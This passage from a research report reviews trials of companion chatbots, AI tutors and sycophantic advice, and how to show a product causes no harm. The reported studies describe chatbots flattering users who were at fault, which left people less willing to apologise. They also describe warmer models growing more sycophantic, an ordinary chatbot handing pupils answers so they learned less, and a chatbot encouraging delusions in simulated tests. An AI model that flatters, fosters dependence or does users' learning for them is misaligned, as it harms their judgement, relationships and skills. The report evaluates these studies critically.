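Participants need to know what they are agreeing to and how to get help. Kirk and colleagues put a "Report Harm" button in every conversation, which ended the session and alerted the researchers. Participants pressed it only for technical problems. They also received educational material each week and a full explanation at the end. Fang and colleagues gave out mental health resources with every survey and watched for extreme use, but saw none. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025), the companion paper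 to that trial by OpenAI's researchers, argues that users should be informed of any experiment on emotional wellbeing and opt in to it. This rules out a technically easy study in which a company secretly gives half its users a clingier model and measures the effects.

Researchers should write down what would stop the trial, either for one participant or for everyone. A participant might have to stop after mentioning suicide or going several nights without sleep. For the trial as a whole, an independent board can compare serious events between the groups. If the groups are the same size and the chatbot makes no difference, each event is equally likely to occur in either group, so the chance that the first five all occur in the chatbot group is 0.5⁵, or about 3%. A board might reasonably pause the trial if that happened. Checking every week increases the risk of a false alarm, but a needless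 pause does much less harm than a preventable suicide.

Ending the trial can also upset people. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, participants' sadness at the end of each week's conversations rose mainly in the last week, when they were about to lose daily access. A survey a few weeks later would show whether such feelings last.

### Text, voice and topic

Fang and colleagues, a team from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, assigned each participant to one of three versions of ChatGPT: text, a neutral voice, or a more expressive, engaging voice. They also assigned each participant one of three kinds of conversation. Some received personal prompts, such as reflecting on what they were grateful for, some received impersonal ones, such as how historical events shaped technology, and the rest chose their own topics. This made nine groups, and 981 people completed the trial.

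The main analysis compared people who had used the chatbot for the same amount of time each day. The table lists its statistically significant differences:

| Comparison | Loneliness | Emotional dependence | Problematic use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral voice against text | −0.04 | −0.07 | −0.03 |
| Engaging voice against text | −0.03 | −0.11 | −0.04 |
| Personal against open topics | +0.03 | −0.06 | −0.03 |

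These differences are small. The standard deviation, a measure of how widely people's scores spread, was 0.73 for emotional dependence early in the trial, so the largest difference in the table is about 0.15 standard deviations. About two-thirds of people usually score within one standard deviation of the average. The results for loneliness are less certain than those for dependence. The analysis included 16 comparisons, covering two voices, two kinds of prompt and four outcomes, and on average one in 20 comparisons will appear significant by chance when there is no real effect.

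Adjusting for time spent creates a more serious problem. People with the engaging voice talked for 6.16 minutes a day and people with text for 4.35, so the voice probably led them to talk for longer. If a feature harms people by keeping them in conversation, comparing only people with equal use hides that harm. It also undoes some of the randomisation, because six minutes a day is average with the engaging voice, but someone who types for that long is unusually keen. A tester deciding whether to release a voice feature should first compare everyone assigned to it with everyone assigned to text, however much they used the chatbot.

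Across all groups, people became slightly less lonely over the month and also socialised slightly less. Every participant used ChatGPT, so the trial can't show whether ChatGPT caused either change. Fang and colleagues point out that holidays or the season could have caused the changes.

These results leave out 1,558 of the 2,539 people who enrolled, because they either left or failed to meet the study's conditions. One condition excluded anyone who missed the daily task three days in a row, so a participant hospitalised with mania on day 12 would have been dropped. If 2% of those who enrolled (about 50 people) had been harmed and had all stopped taking part, the results from the 981 who finished would show no sign of it. The usual safeguard is to keep asking everyone for their outcomes, including people who stop using the product, and to analyse each person in the group they were first assigned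 to.

The trial could also have missed harm in its first week. Fang and colleagues took their baseline measures of dependence and problematic use at the end of that week, so any earlier rise would be included in the baseline.

### Why heavy use is different

The best-known result from this trial is that people who used ChatGPT more each day were lonelier at the end, socialised less, and had higher scores for dependence and problematic use. The researchers randomly assigned the version and the topic, but participants chose how long to talk beyond the five-minute minimum. The result is therefore a correlation, although it is often quoted as evidence that heavy use makes people lonely.

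Phang and colleagues give an example of how confusing such correlations can be. Participants who socialised less at the start tended to use ChatGPT more (a correlation of −0.09), and those who used it more tended to socialise less by the end (−0.217). People who started out less sociable became slightly more sociable on average, although the two correlations seem to imply the opposite. This may be regression to the mean again, since an unusually quiet first week is often followed by more typical ones.

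Fang and colleagues adjusted for how lonely and how sociable people were at the start, but couldn't adjust for later events in their lives. If someone's closest friend moves away in the second week, that person may become lonelier and also talk to ChatGPT more, without either causing the other. Even if the correlation of −0.217 were entirely causal, differences in use would account for only about 5% of the variation in how people's socialising changed (0.217² ≈ 0.047).

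The same project shows that comparing people who chose voice with people who chose text can mislead. In ordinary ChatGPT use, most of the emotional signals that Phang and colleagues looked for were 3 to 10 times as common in voice conversations as in text. When participants were randomly assigned to voice or text, the signals were not clearly more common in the voice groups. The difference in ordinary use probably arose because people who want an emotional conversation tend to choose voice.

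Even the heaviest user in this trial averaged under 28 minutes a day, so the results are very weak evidence about someone who talks to a companion chatbot for three hours every night. To find out whether time spent with a chatbot itself causes harm, researchers would have to randomise it. It would be hard to justify asking people to spend three hours a day with a chatbot they suspect is harmful, but researchers could recruit people who already do and randomly assign half of them a daily limit.

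### Replika, word games and strangers

Comparing use of a product with another activity comes closer to measuring the whole product's effects. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) assigned 183 people to either use the companion app Replika or play word games such as Wordle for at least ten minutes a day over 21 days. Participants submitted time-stamped screenshots as proof, and 155 finished. The groups didn't differ significantly in loneliness, social health or how much people thought the activity had affected their relationships.

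The trial had fewer than 80 people in each group, so it could easily have missed a moderate effect. It also can't show that Replika has no effect on loneliness, because both activities might have reduced it. It does provide some evidence against a large average effect, good or bad, from a few weeks of light use.

The Replika group did report a stronger desire for social connection after one week and again after two, averaging 1.95 and 1.94 on a five-point scale, against 1.46 and 1.49 for the word-game group. By day 21 the difference was no longer significant. Guingrich and Graziano interpret it as a desire to connect with other people, which would be encouraging. But the questions were whether participants wanted or needed someone to talk to, support or company "right now", and someone becoming dependent on a chatbot could also agree with all three.

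People who saw Replika as more human also said that it had helped their relationships more, with a strong correlation of 0.71 by the last day. However, their scores on an 18-question scale of social health showed no such pattern. Asking users whether a companion app has improved their relationships may therefore mostly measure how they feel about the app.

Four weeks after the trial, 22% of survey respondents in the Replika group said they had kept using the app, compared with 62% of those in the word-game group who said they had kept playing. This is reassuring about people who started using a companion app because researchers paid them to, but less so about people who download one because they are lonely. Daily word puzzles are also a demanding comparison because people are very likely to return to them.

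In a trial published in 2026, University of British Columbia researchers assigned 296 first-semester students to text a randomly chosen fellow student, chat with a supportive AI "friend" or write one sentence in a journal each day for two weeks. Only the students who texted another person became less lonely, and the chatbot worked no better than the journal, according to UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026). Their loneliness fell by about 9%, according to 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*.

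Both comparisons are useful. Keeping a journal takes almost no effort, so if a chatbot can't beat it, the evidence that the chatbot relieves loneliness in people like these is weak. The human partner was unusually good, though. A fellow newcomer at the same university shares many of the same worries and might become a friend, while someone who is housebound may have no such person to text. A company should have to pass the human comparison if it advertises its chatbot as a substitute for friendship, but not if it claims only to offer something to people with nobody to talk to.

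### A warmer and a colder model

Kirk and colleagues changed one trait of a model and kept the rest as similar as they could. They worked with Llama 3.1 70B, a model whose internal workings are open to researchers, and found a direction in its internal numbers that corresponds to seeking a relationship with the user. They then added more or less of it while the model was writing:

new internal state = old internal state + λ × relationship-seeking direction

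The model was warm, talked about its "feelings" and tried to build a bond at λ = 1, and was formal and impersonal at λ = −1. Written instructions can have a similar effect, but users can undo them. When simulated users asked the model to change its manner halfway through a conversation, its relationship-seeking score shifted by about four points out of ten with written instructions, but by less than 0.25 points when its manner had been set with λ.

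Participants talked to their version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Researchers also randomly assigned them to discuss either emotional topics or British politics, and to use a model that either did or did not remember earlier conversations. Only 9% of those who began the conversations did not finish, and this share was similar across the groups.

After a month, people given the relationship-seeking versions (λ above zero) and people given the relationship-avoiding ones (λ below zero) had the same average emotional health score, which combined depression, anxiety and general wellbeing. The difference was 0.00 standard deviations (95% interval −0.05 to 0.05, the range of true differences reasonably compatible with the data). Social health didn't differ significantly either.

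People grew more attached to the relationship-seeking versions. On scales from 0 to 100, people with these versions were 6 points sadder when the week's conversations ended and, by the end of the month, 5.8 points more inclined to seek AI companionship in future. Participants rated these versions 11 points more engaging than the colder ones in the first session, but only 4 points more engaging by the twentieth. A developer who chooses between two models by asking people which one they prefer after a single chat will therefore overestimate how much users will enjoy the warmer one a month later.

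Kirk and colleagues also looked for people who became sadder at separation while enjoying the conversations less, a pattern they describe as a signal of dependency. One more person showed this pattern for every 23 who had a relationship-seeking version instead of a relationship-avoiding one. When relationship-seeking was combined with emotional topics, it was one more for every 11. The pattern describes trends in ratings over four weeks, so someone whose ratings changed only a little could fit it. Fitting the pattern is a reason to follow someone for longer, but it isn't enough for a diagnosis.

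The behavioural measure is harder to interpret. At the end, 44% of participants chose to say goodbye to the AI. In a separate study with only one session per person, the odds of saying goodbye were half as high, which corresponds to about 28% of participants. But Kirk and colleagues didn't randomly assign people to the two studies, and relationship-seeking versions as a group didn't produce significantly more goodbyes than the colder ones. Some participants probably said goodbye just to be polite.

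The finding of no difference in emotional health is the most precise result in any of these trials and the easiest to overstate. Everyone in the comparison talked to an AI, so the trial shows only that the warmer model was no better or worse for average emotional health than the colder one. If both models had harmed users equally, the difference would still be zero. An average can also hide harm to a small minority. If one user in 50 declined severely, by two standard deviations, and nobody else changed, the average would fall by only 0.04 standard deviations, which is inside the interval.

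Attachment peaked at a moderate level of relationship-seeking, λ = 0.5, and fell when the model became more effusive. Kirk and colleagues put the typical model released in 2025 at about 0.28, so a small increase in warmth could move a product towards the peak. Increasing relationship-seeking also made the model more sycophantic. Its score on a sycophancy test rose from 36.9% to 88.6% across a slightly wider range of settings than the trial used. Some of the extra attachment may therefore have come from flattery, which a developer could reduce without making the model cold.

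The topic of conversation mattered slightly more than the manner. People who spent the month discussing their emotions had emotional health 0.06 standard deviations lower than people who discussed politics (interval −0.11 to −0.01). Compared with participants in the single-session study, the politics group had better emotional health and the emotional group was no worse. Kirk and colleagues suggest that emotional conversations may have kept people from a benefit they could have had elsewhere, but this relies on comparing two studies, and participants were not randomised between them.

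### A year with Character.AI

A one-month trial will miss a harm that takes a year to develop. In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI and heard back from 439 of them in a second survey about 12 months later. People who were more involved with chatbots at the start tended to remain so, and those who were more involved at the second survey tended to have lower wellbeing. The indirect link from early involvement to later wellbeing was tiny, at −0.02 to −0.03 standard deviations for each standard deviation of involvement. Heavier users also spent less time with other people in person, which statistically accounted for much of the link between their use and their wellbeing.

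An effect of −0.03 would fit inside the interval that Kirk and colleagues reported, so this result does not necessarily contradict the month-long trials. The two studies also made different comparisons, one between versions of a model and the other between people who used chatbots more or less.

The longer study followed people for more time but did not randomise them. Zhang and colleagues measured time spent with other people only in the second survey, at the same time as the wellbeing it was supposed to explain. Someone who moved to a new city between the surveys might have less company, feel worse and talk to Character.AI more, and the data would look the same as if the chatbot had displaced their friends. Everyone in the study had been using the app for at least a month when it began, and half had used it for more than a year. The study therefore could not have included people who tried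 the app, felt worse and quit within a fortnight.

Nearly 63% of the participants did not return for the second survey. The odds of returning were about 37% lower for each standard deviation of heavier use, and about 27% lower for each standard deviation of higher wellbeing. The true link between use and wellbeing is stronger than the published one if heavy users who had become miserable were the most likely to drop out, and weaker if heavy users who were thriving were the most likely to.

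The reason for the losses is somewhat reassuring. About 60% of the original participants were no longer active on Prolific, the site where Zhang and colleagues had recruited them, and nearly everyone who was still active replied. Leaving a survey site seems less likely to signal harm than refusing to discuss a chatbot, although someone in a serious crisis might well stop filling in surveys for money. Zhang and colleagues applied a statistical correction based on who tended to return, but no correction can fully recover the outcomes of people whose reasons for leaving nobody measured.

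A month is also too short to capture events that may matter more than daily use. Over a year, a user may lose a job or a partner, or the company may change the chatbot's personality or shut it down, as happened with Soulmate. A practical compromise is to run a randomised trial for a month or two and then survey the same people for another year. Participants can use whatever they like after the trial ends, which weakens the comparison, but the groups will at least have started out similar.

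### People whom trials leave out

Fang, Guingrich, Kirk and their colleagues admitted no one under 18 to their three trials. They allowed adults with mental health problems to take part, but didn't specifically recruit people with psychosis or in a suicidal crisis, who are unlikely to complete a daily task for a month. Phang and colleagues acknowledge that they did not directly study vulnerable users.

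There are good ethical reasons to limit who takes part in these trials and what they are exposed to. A person who is losing touch with reality may not be able to weigh the risks of taking part. Children can't consent for themselves, and a teenager whose parents have to approve the study may not tell the chatbot or the researchers what is wrong at home. Researchers also aren't allowed to assign participants to a product they expect to be harmful, such as a chatbot that encouraged delusions in simulated tests.

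But these people will still use the product once it is on sale, even if they are left out of the trial. They won't have a "Report Harm" button connected to a research team, and the first evidence of how the product affects them will come from their use as customers.

Researchers can learn something about vulnerable users by comparing the more vulnerable adults in an ordinary trial with the other participants. Guingrich and Graziano divided their Replika users into 31 who scored worse on loneliness, self-esteem and similar measures and 47 who scored better, and found no significant difference in how much the app had affected their social lives. This is weak reassurance, because 31 people is a small group and being lonelier than average is very different from being in crisis.

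A better substitute is to randomly assign people a protection instead of a risk. The maker of a companion app could recruit adults who already use it heavily and give half of them a version that encourages contact with friends, while the rest keep the current one. Nobody receives anything worse than they already had, and the trial includes the people who matter most. The change should be gradual, since some users may experience it as losing someone. This design works for updates and new safeguards, but it can't test a product that nobody uses yet.

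The maker of a new product can widen the trial in stages, starting with adults at low risk. The next stage could add adults who have recovered from depression, with a clinician who sees their weekly scores and can take them out of the trial. If neither group came to harm, older teenagers could join with their own and their parents' agreement. For people in acute psychosis or a suicidal crisis, the main evidence will probably still be simulated users and clinicians' case reports. Neither can show what the chatbot caused, so a maker who relies on them should also limit what the product does when it detects a crisis.

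## Measuring effects on learning, judgement and skill

Trials of learning are in one way easier to run than trials of loneliness, because researchers can set an exam. The basic design has two stages. In the first, people work on a task, and researchers randomly choose who may use the AI. This stage measures performance, which is how good the work is while help is available. In the second, researchers test everyone without the AI to measure learning, which is what people can do by themselves afterwards.

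A chatbot can improve a pupil's performance while reducing how much the pupil learns. Pupils get better at equations by working through them, so if a chatbot supplies the answers, the worksheet improves but the pupil misses the practice. If the chatbot instead explains a step the pupil didn't understand, both performance and learning improve. Because the worksheet improves in both cases, it can't be used on its own to tell whether the pupil learned more.

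### An ordinary chatbot and a tutor in Turkish classrooms

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani et al., 2024) tested two versions of GPT-4 at a large Turkish high school. Nearly 1,000 pupils in about fifty classes took part in four 90-minute sessions, which covered about 15% of the term's mathematics. In each session, a teacher reviewed a topic, then the pupils worked on practice problems and sat an exam with books and laptops closed. Each exam problem closely resembled a practice problem.

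The researchers assigned whole classes to practise under one of three conditions. One group had only books and notes. Another had "GPT Base", an ordinary chatbot with a short instruction to help with the problem. The third had "GPT Tutor", which used the same model but also had the correct solution, teachers' notes on common mistakes and an instruction to give hints and never the full answer. The table shows each chatbot's estimated effect added to the average for the group with only books and notes.

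| Average score out of 100 | Practice | Exam without help |
|---|---|---|
| Books and notes | 28.4 | 32.1 |
| GPT Base | 42.1 | 26.7 |
| GPT Tutor | 64.5 | 31.7 |

GPT Base raised practice scores by 48% but lowered exam scores by 17%. The exam drop was 5.4 points, or about 0.2 standard deviations, with a 95% interval of roughly 1 to 10 points, so its direction is fairly certain but its size isn't. GPT Tutor raised practice scores by 127% and left exam scores about the same. A company selling it could truthfully advertise the practice gain, although its users had learned no more than pupils with a textbook.

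GPT Base may have harmed pupils' learning because they copied its answers or because many of those answers were wrong. The pupils' most common message was "What is the answer?", which suggests that they were copying. GPT Base solved the practice problems correctly only 51% of the time, but Bastani and colleagues found no clear sign that its errors of reasoning on a practice problem lowered pupils' marks further on the matching exam problem. The comparison with GPT Tutor can't separate the two explanations, because that version both had the correct answers and withheld them. Testing a version that had the correct answers and gave them on request would separate them.

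The pupils misjudged how the tools had affected them. Those with GPT Base didn't think they had learned less, and those with GPT Tutor thought they had done significantly better in the exam.

Students took the exam straight after the practice, so the trial didn't measure what they remembered a week later. It also used GPT-4, an old model that makes far more mistakes in school mathematics than newer ones. A more accurate chatbot would raise practice scores further, but it would not remove the harm if copying caused it.

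### Programmers learning a new library

*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) reports a similar trial with 52 programmers, run through a research programme at Anthropic. Anthropic describes the programmers as mostly junior, though more than half had been coding for at least seven years. None had used Trio, a library of ready-made code for programs that do several things at once. They had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks using Trio, and half had an assistant based on GPT-4o that could write the whole solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

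Programmers with the AI assistant scored 4.15 points lower on the 27-point quiz than those without it, a difference of 0.74 standard deviations. With 26 people in each group, the true difference could plausibly be from about 0.2 to 1.3 standard deviations. The gap was widest on debugging questions, which ask people to find and explain errors in code. The programmers without AI had run into more errors during the tasks and had to fix them alone. The assistant didn't make people significantly faster on average, although everyone who had it finished both tasks and four of the others did not.

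How participants used the assistant seemed to affect their quiz scores. Seven asked it only about concepts and averaged 65%. Four had it write all the code and averaged 39%, and four who kept asking it to fix or check their work averaged 24%. These groups are tiny. Participants also chose their own approach, so those who asked about concepts may have been more curious to begin with. Shen and Tamkin told everyone to work as fast as possible and paid a flat fee, which gave participants little reason to linger over an explanation. Many employees work under similar pressure, but a student learning in their free time may not.

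In the first pilot study, 35% of the participants told to work without AI used it anyway. Stricter instructions reduced this only to about 25%, and the researchers solved the problem by moving to a platform where they could record screens. Without such supervision, some people taking an "unaided" test may be using AI.

### When AI helps people learn

Some trials find that AI helps students learn. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay about it. Students who were allowed AI scored 0.28 standard deviations higher on an unaided test immediately afterwards and 0.21 higher a week later. They also wrote better essays without AI in the second session. *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort* (Fischer,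 Rau and Rilke, 2025) also reports a benefit, in a trial with 334 university students preparing for an exam.

The undergraduates used AI differently from the Turkish pupils. They most often asked it to explain a concept, and among those who used it, only 9% relied on it mainly to do the work for them. That group handed in better essays than students without AI, but when they wrote unaided a week later, the advantage was gone. A chatbot will therefore probably look better when tested on motivated undergraduates in a supervised laboratory than on tired 15-year-olds.

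Contractor and Reyes gave both groups the same amount of time because they wanted to measure learning per hour. At home, people can stop as soon as the work is done. *PAUSE* (2026) cites an analysis of 3.2 million interactions with a tutoring program over ten years. After the release of ChatGPT, students spent much less time on the kinds of problem that AI can solve, and they later did worse on supervised tests of retention. The students were not randomised, but the result suggests a harm that a trial with fixed study time will miss.

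### The EEG study and "cognitive debt"

*Your Brain on ChatGPT* (Kosmyna, Hauptmann and colleagues, 2025), a study of essay writing at the MIT Media Lab, popularised the phrase "cognitive debt". In the study, 54 people wrote essays with a language model, with a search engine or with no tools. Each person used the same method for three sessions while electroencephalography (EEG) recorded their brain activity through electrodes on the scalp. In a fourth session, 18 of them switched: those who had used the model wrote without it, and those who had used no tools wrote with it.

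The group that used the model showed the weakest connectivity, a measure of how strongly activity in different brain regions is statistically linked. They also felt the least ownership of their essays and struggled to quote from them. When they wrote without the model in the fourth session, their connectivity was still reduced in some frequency bands.

"Debt" suggests that saving effort now weakens people's abilities later. To show this, the researchers would have needed to compare former users of the model with people who had written unaided throughout, on a new task. The fourth session had no such comparison group, because the writers who had used no tools were now using the model. It also reused earlier essay topics, and familiarity with them might change brain activity too. Lower brain activity during an easier task doesn't show that people's abilities have weakened.

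Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026), in their *Comment on* the study, calculate that it needed about 159 participants for a 95% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect. On the same assumptions, even the more usual 80% chance would require about 100. They also point out that the researchers ran up to 1,000 statistical tests on the EEG data without making clear how they corrected for running so many. Chance alone could make about 50 of those tests look significant.

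Quoting is also a weak measure of learning, because people can understand an argument and still find it hard to recite a sentence they didn't write. Stanković and colleagues note that the search engine group quoted their essays about as well as the group with no tools, which doesn't fit the idea that any outside help builds up a cognitive debt.

Kosmyna has been more careful about the study than many people who cite it. When Scientific American asked about long-term effects on thinking for *Does Using ChatGPT Change Your Brain Activity?*, Kosmyna replied, "We don't have any of these answers in this paper." The study still gives testers a reasonable hypothesis, that people remember less of what a model wrote for them. Testers could check this without electrodes by asking people to defend their essay's argument a week later.

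### Flattering advice

An exam works for skills with right answers, but judgement about other people is harder to mark. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) first tested how 11 models responded to 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had judged the writers of all these posts to be at fault, but the models sided with them in 51% of cases on average.

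The researchers then measured outcomes in three experiments with 2,405 people. In the most realistic one, 800 participants discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. On a seven-point scale, people who got a sycophantic version rated themselves about one point more "in the right" and half a point less willing to apologise or make amends than people who got a disapproving version. The effects were larger in the other two experiments, where participants imagined themselves in a conflict that users of the Reddit forum had already judged. Neither a warmer tone nor telling people that the advice came from an AI significantly changed these effects.

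The comparison exaggerates what flattery alone does because, in the 2025 preprint, Cheng and colleagues told the other version to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". Flattery might have raised people's ratings by half a point while criticism lowered them by the same amount. The researchers found that people often took neutral replies as approval, so a group that received no advice would have been a cleaner baseline. In the live conversations, nobody knew who had been at fault, so some of the people who became more sure of themselves may have been right. All the experiments measured intentions straight after reading or chatting, so they can't show whether anyone failed to apologise the following week.

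Participants preferred the version that agreed with them. In the live conversations they rated its replies 9% higher in quality, trusted it more and were 13% more inclined to use it again. A company that chose between the two versions by user ratings would release the one that made people less willing to apologise.

Users sometimes judge their own learning accurately. In the undergraduate trial, students who had been allowed to use AI estimated its effect on their scores fairly accurately, and the programmers who worked without AI correctly reported that they had learned more. But the Turkish pupils were badly mistaken, so ratings can't replace the exam. When ratings rise but unaided scores fall, testers have reason to examine the product more closely.

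Cheng and colleagues want regulators to require audits of sycophancy before release. They measure how often a model endorses what the user did. The sycophantic version in the live experiment endorsed users about as often as leading commercial models do, so this measure, unlike most measures of behaviour, has some experimental evidence of how a model with such a score affects people.

### A test to run before release

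A company that wants to release a homework assistant for 15-year-olds can begin with a cheap behaviour check, asking the assistant for the answers to a few hundred problems and counting how often it gives the whole solution. It should also repeat each request several times in the same conversation. *SafeTutors* (2026), a benchmark for AI tutors, found an average "pedagogical harm" rate across 11 models of 17.7% in single replies and 77.8% over several turns.

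The trial should test a skill that pupils haven't yet mastered and will have to use unaided, such as solving linear equations. Pupils should use the assistant as they would at home, for as long as they like, with the usual rewards for handing in good work. If the researchers tell them to use it wisely, the trial will also test that advice.

Pupils should take one unaided test at the end of the session and another at least a week later, with different questions of the same difficulty. The second test is needed because an immediate test partly measures what is still fresh in the mind. If the school exam comes a month after the lesson, a month is a better delay. Someone has to supervise both tests, and the researchers should ask pupils what AI they used in between.

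**Comparison group.** Comparing pupils who use the assistant with a group who use books and web search shows whether the assistant is better or worse than studying without AI. But many pupils already use a general chatbot, so a second comparison group should use one. An assistant that teaches less than a textbook but more than the chatbot it replaces might still leave pupils better off.

The company should set the **smallest effect of concern** before the trial, and it helps to translate it into an outcome people care about. If 16% of pupils normally fail an exam and scores follow a bell curve, a fall of 0.2 standard deviations raises the failure rate to about 21%, and a fall of 0.1 raises it to about 18%. A company that considers five extra failures per hundred pupils unacceptable has to set its limit below 0.2. A lower limit makes the trial much more expensive because it requires more pupils.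 For an 80% chance of detecting a fall of 0.2, the trial needs about 390 pupils in each group, and for a fall of 0.1 it needs about 1,570. A good test of ability beforehand can halve these numbers, but assigning whole classes instead of individuals increases them. The Turkish trial's interval for GPT Tutor ran from a fall of 0.11 standard deviations to a gain of 0.08, so it ruled out a harm of 0.2 but not quite one of 0.1.

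A product for people who already have a skill needs a longer trial. Researchers would test everyone unaided, have them work with or without the AI for some months, and test them unaided again. The fall of about 6% in doctors' ability to find tumours came from a broadly similar study. Researchers need the group working without AI to tell whether the AI caused such a fall.

To test the effects of advice, researchers can replace the exam with disputes where an independent panel agrees on who was at fault. Participants judge fault before and after talking to the product, and another group gets no advice. If the disputes are the participants' own, researchers can message them two weeks later to ask whether they have apologised.

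### When lost skill counts as harm

Most adults would be better at long division if calculators didn't exist, and few of them mind. So a fall in unaided scores isn't automatically a harm. One way to judge the trade is to ask how often the tool will be there. Let a be the share of occasions when it is available, g the gain when it is and l the loss when it isn't. The trade is worthwhile if

a × g > (1 − a) × l

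In a school, the real value of g is close to zero, because pupils do exercises to learn and nobody needs the answers. Using the measured values for GPT Base, 13.7 points for g and 5.4 for l, would therefore be misleading, since the trade would seem worthwhile if the chatbot were available more than 5.4 / (13.7 + 5.4) ≈ 28% of the time. At work, g can be large, because an employer needs the code. However, the programmers in Shen and Tamkin's trial weren't significantly faster with AI, so on average they gave up some learning for little in return.

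The formula also assumes that the skill is useless while the tool is available. Bastani and colleagues argue that chatbots differ from calculators because they cover a much wider range of intellectual skills and are often wrong. A person who relies on an unreliable tool needs enough skill to check it. They give the example of aircraft autopilot, which the US Federal Aviation Administration recommended that pilots minimise using because they were overusing it. In the programming trial, AI users fell furthest behind in debugging, the skill they would need to check the AI's code. This argument weakens as models make fewer mistakes, but rare mistakes are also harder to notice.

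A lost skill matters more if later learning depends on it. An adult who forgets how to find the slope of a line may never miss it, but a 15-year-old who never learns it will struggle with calculus. Contractor and Reyes cite a study in which an AI drafting assistant improved the later unaided work of senior patent lawyers but not of junior ones. The same product can therefore be a reasonable trade for an expert but harmful to a beginner, and a trial that averages their results may misstate the effect on both.

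Adults are entitled to give up a skill for convenience, just as they can stop memorising phone numbers. But they can choose this only if they know what they are giving up, and the Turkish pupils who used GPT Base didn't know. A company that defends a loss of skill as the user's choice should publish users' test results without the AI where users will see them.

None of the scores described earlier from OpenAI's and Anthropic's 2026 system cards measures what users can do unaided after a delay. AI companies have supported outcome studies separately from these cards. Shen and Tamkin's trial is one, but it used GPT-4o, which another company had released long before, so it couldn't inform the decision to release a Claude model. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025) describes a randomised trial of Google's LearnLM tutor in British classrooms, where human tutors supervised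 the model and approved most of its messages without changes. The trial tested supervised use, not a pupil using the model alone at home, and the paper acknowledges that measuring longer-term effects on learning "will require a different approach".

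## What a finding of no harm shows

When a company says its tests found no harm, it could mean that nobody looked for harm, that researchers looked and found nothing statistically significant, or that they showed any harm to be smaller than a limit set in advance. A company that has to prove its product safe must show the third. Companies and researchers often present the first two as if they were equally good evidence.

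### Not looking, not finding and ruling out

Studies of mental health chatbots often do not address harm. *Large Language Model–Based Chatbots and Agentic AI for Mental Health Counseling*, a review of 20 studies, found that only three briefly mentioned potential harms and that none systematically checked its model in high-risk situations. Of the 14 trials in *Patient Engagement with Conversational Agents in Health Applications 2016–2022*, 12 did not properly report harms or unintended effects. No study in a third review, *Clinical Efficacy, Therapeutic Mechanisms, and Implementation Features of Cognitive Behavioral Therapy–Based Chatbots*, reported a serious adverse event directly attributable to a chatbot, but many provided no information on adverse events. A company could accurately advertise the first of these findings while omitting that many studies gave no such information.

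*Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, recommends asking how thoroughly researchers looked for harm, how many people they followed, and for how long whenever a study reports zero events. If researchers ask participants only whether they like an app, they will record no suicidal thoughts, even if many participants have them.

Researchers who look for harm often report "no significant difference". Altman and Bland (1995), in *Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence*, warn that this usually means only that the study lacks evidence of a difference. Their example is a trial of two treatments for internal bleeding. The trial's researchers had calculated that they needed 1,800 patients but studied 100, which gave them a 5% chance of a significant result even if the difference they cared about was real. They concluded that the treatments were equally effective,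 although their data were compatible with cure rates up to 20 percentage points apart.

Statistical power is the chance that a study detects an effect of a given size if the effect exists. Guingrich and Graziano's trial of Replika, which found no significant effect on loneliness, had about 77 people in each group at the end. That gave it roughly 80% power to detect a difference of 0.45 standard deviations, but only 24% power to detect one of 0.2. If Replika had made people lonelier by 0.2 standard deviations, the trial would still most likely have found no significant effect.

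### Zero failures in n conversations

The simplest limit to work out is for a test in which nothing goes wrong. Suppose a chatbot fails in a share p of conversations, and each conversation is independent of the others. The chance that n conversations are all clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3

p ≈ 3 / n

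The last step works because ln(1 − p) is very close to −p when p is small. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended the rule to surgeons reporting operations with no deaths or complications, and said it is valid for n above 30.

SIM-VAIL, the simulated-user test described earlier, ran 810 conversations and found many failures. If it had found none, the upper limit on the failure rate would still have been 3/810, or 0.37%, which is about 3,700 failures per million conversations. Lowering that limit to 1 in 100,000 would take about 300,000 conversations without a failure.

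The 0.37% limit is too low for any single product, because SIM-VAIL divided its 810 conversations among nine chatbots. Each had only 90, and 90 clean conversations give a limit of 3.3%. Failures the judge misses also raise the limit. If it catches only 80% of failures, 810 apparently clean conversations count as about 648, and the limit rises from 0.37% to 0.46%.

The limit is also per conversation, not per person. If failures occur at random, someone who has 100 conversations a year with a chatbot that fails in 0.37% of them has a 31% chance of experiencing at least one failure that year.

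The 300,000 conversations have to come from the kind of use the tester is concerned about. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) used an automated system to classify 1.5 million conversations with Claude and found signs of severe vulnerability in the user in about one in 300. A random sample of 300,000 would contain only about 1,000 conversations with such users. If none of the 300,000 showed harm, the tester could claim that harm occurs in at most 1 in 100,000 conversations overall, but only that it occurs in at most 3 in 1,000 conversations with severely vulnerable users. Reaching the 1 in 100,000 limit for them would take about 90 million random conversations, so sampling their conversations separately makes much more sense.

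### A rare harm in a trial

If a companion chatbot seriously harms one user in 1,000, a trial of 500 users has about a 61% chance (0.999⁵⁰⁰) of including no seriously harmed user. With ten million users, it would seriously harm 10,000 people.

If a chatbot caused a psychological crisis in one user in 1,000, a group of about 3,000 users would have a 95% chance of including at least one case. But one case would prove little, because people also have crises for other reasons. Suppose two people in 1,000 would have had a crisis during the trial anyway, and the chatbot raises this to three. A trial would need about 39,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the increase. Nobody has run a chatbot trial close to that size, and most companies could not run one before release.

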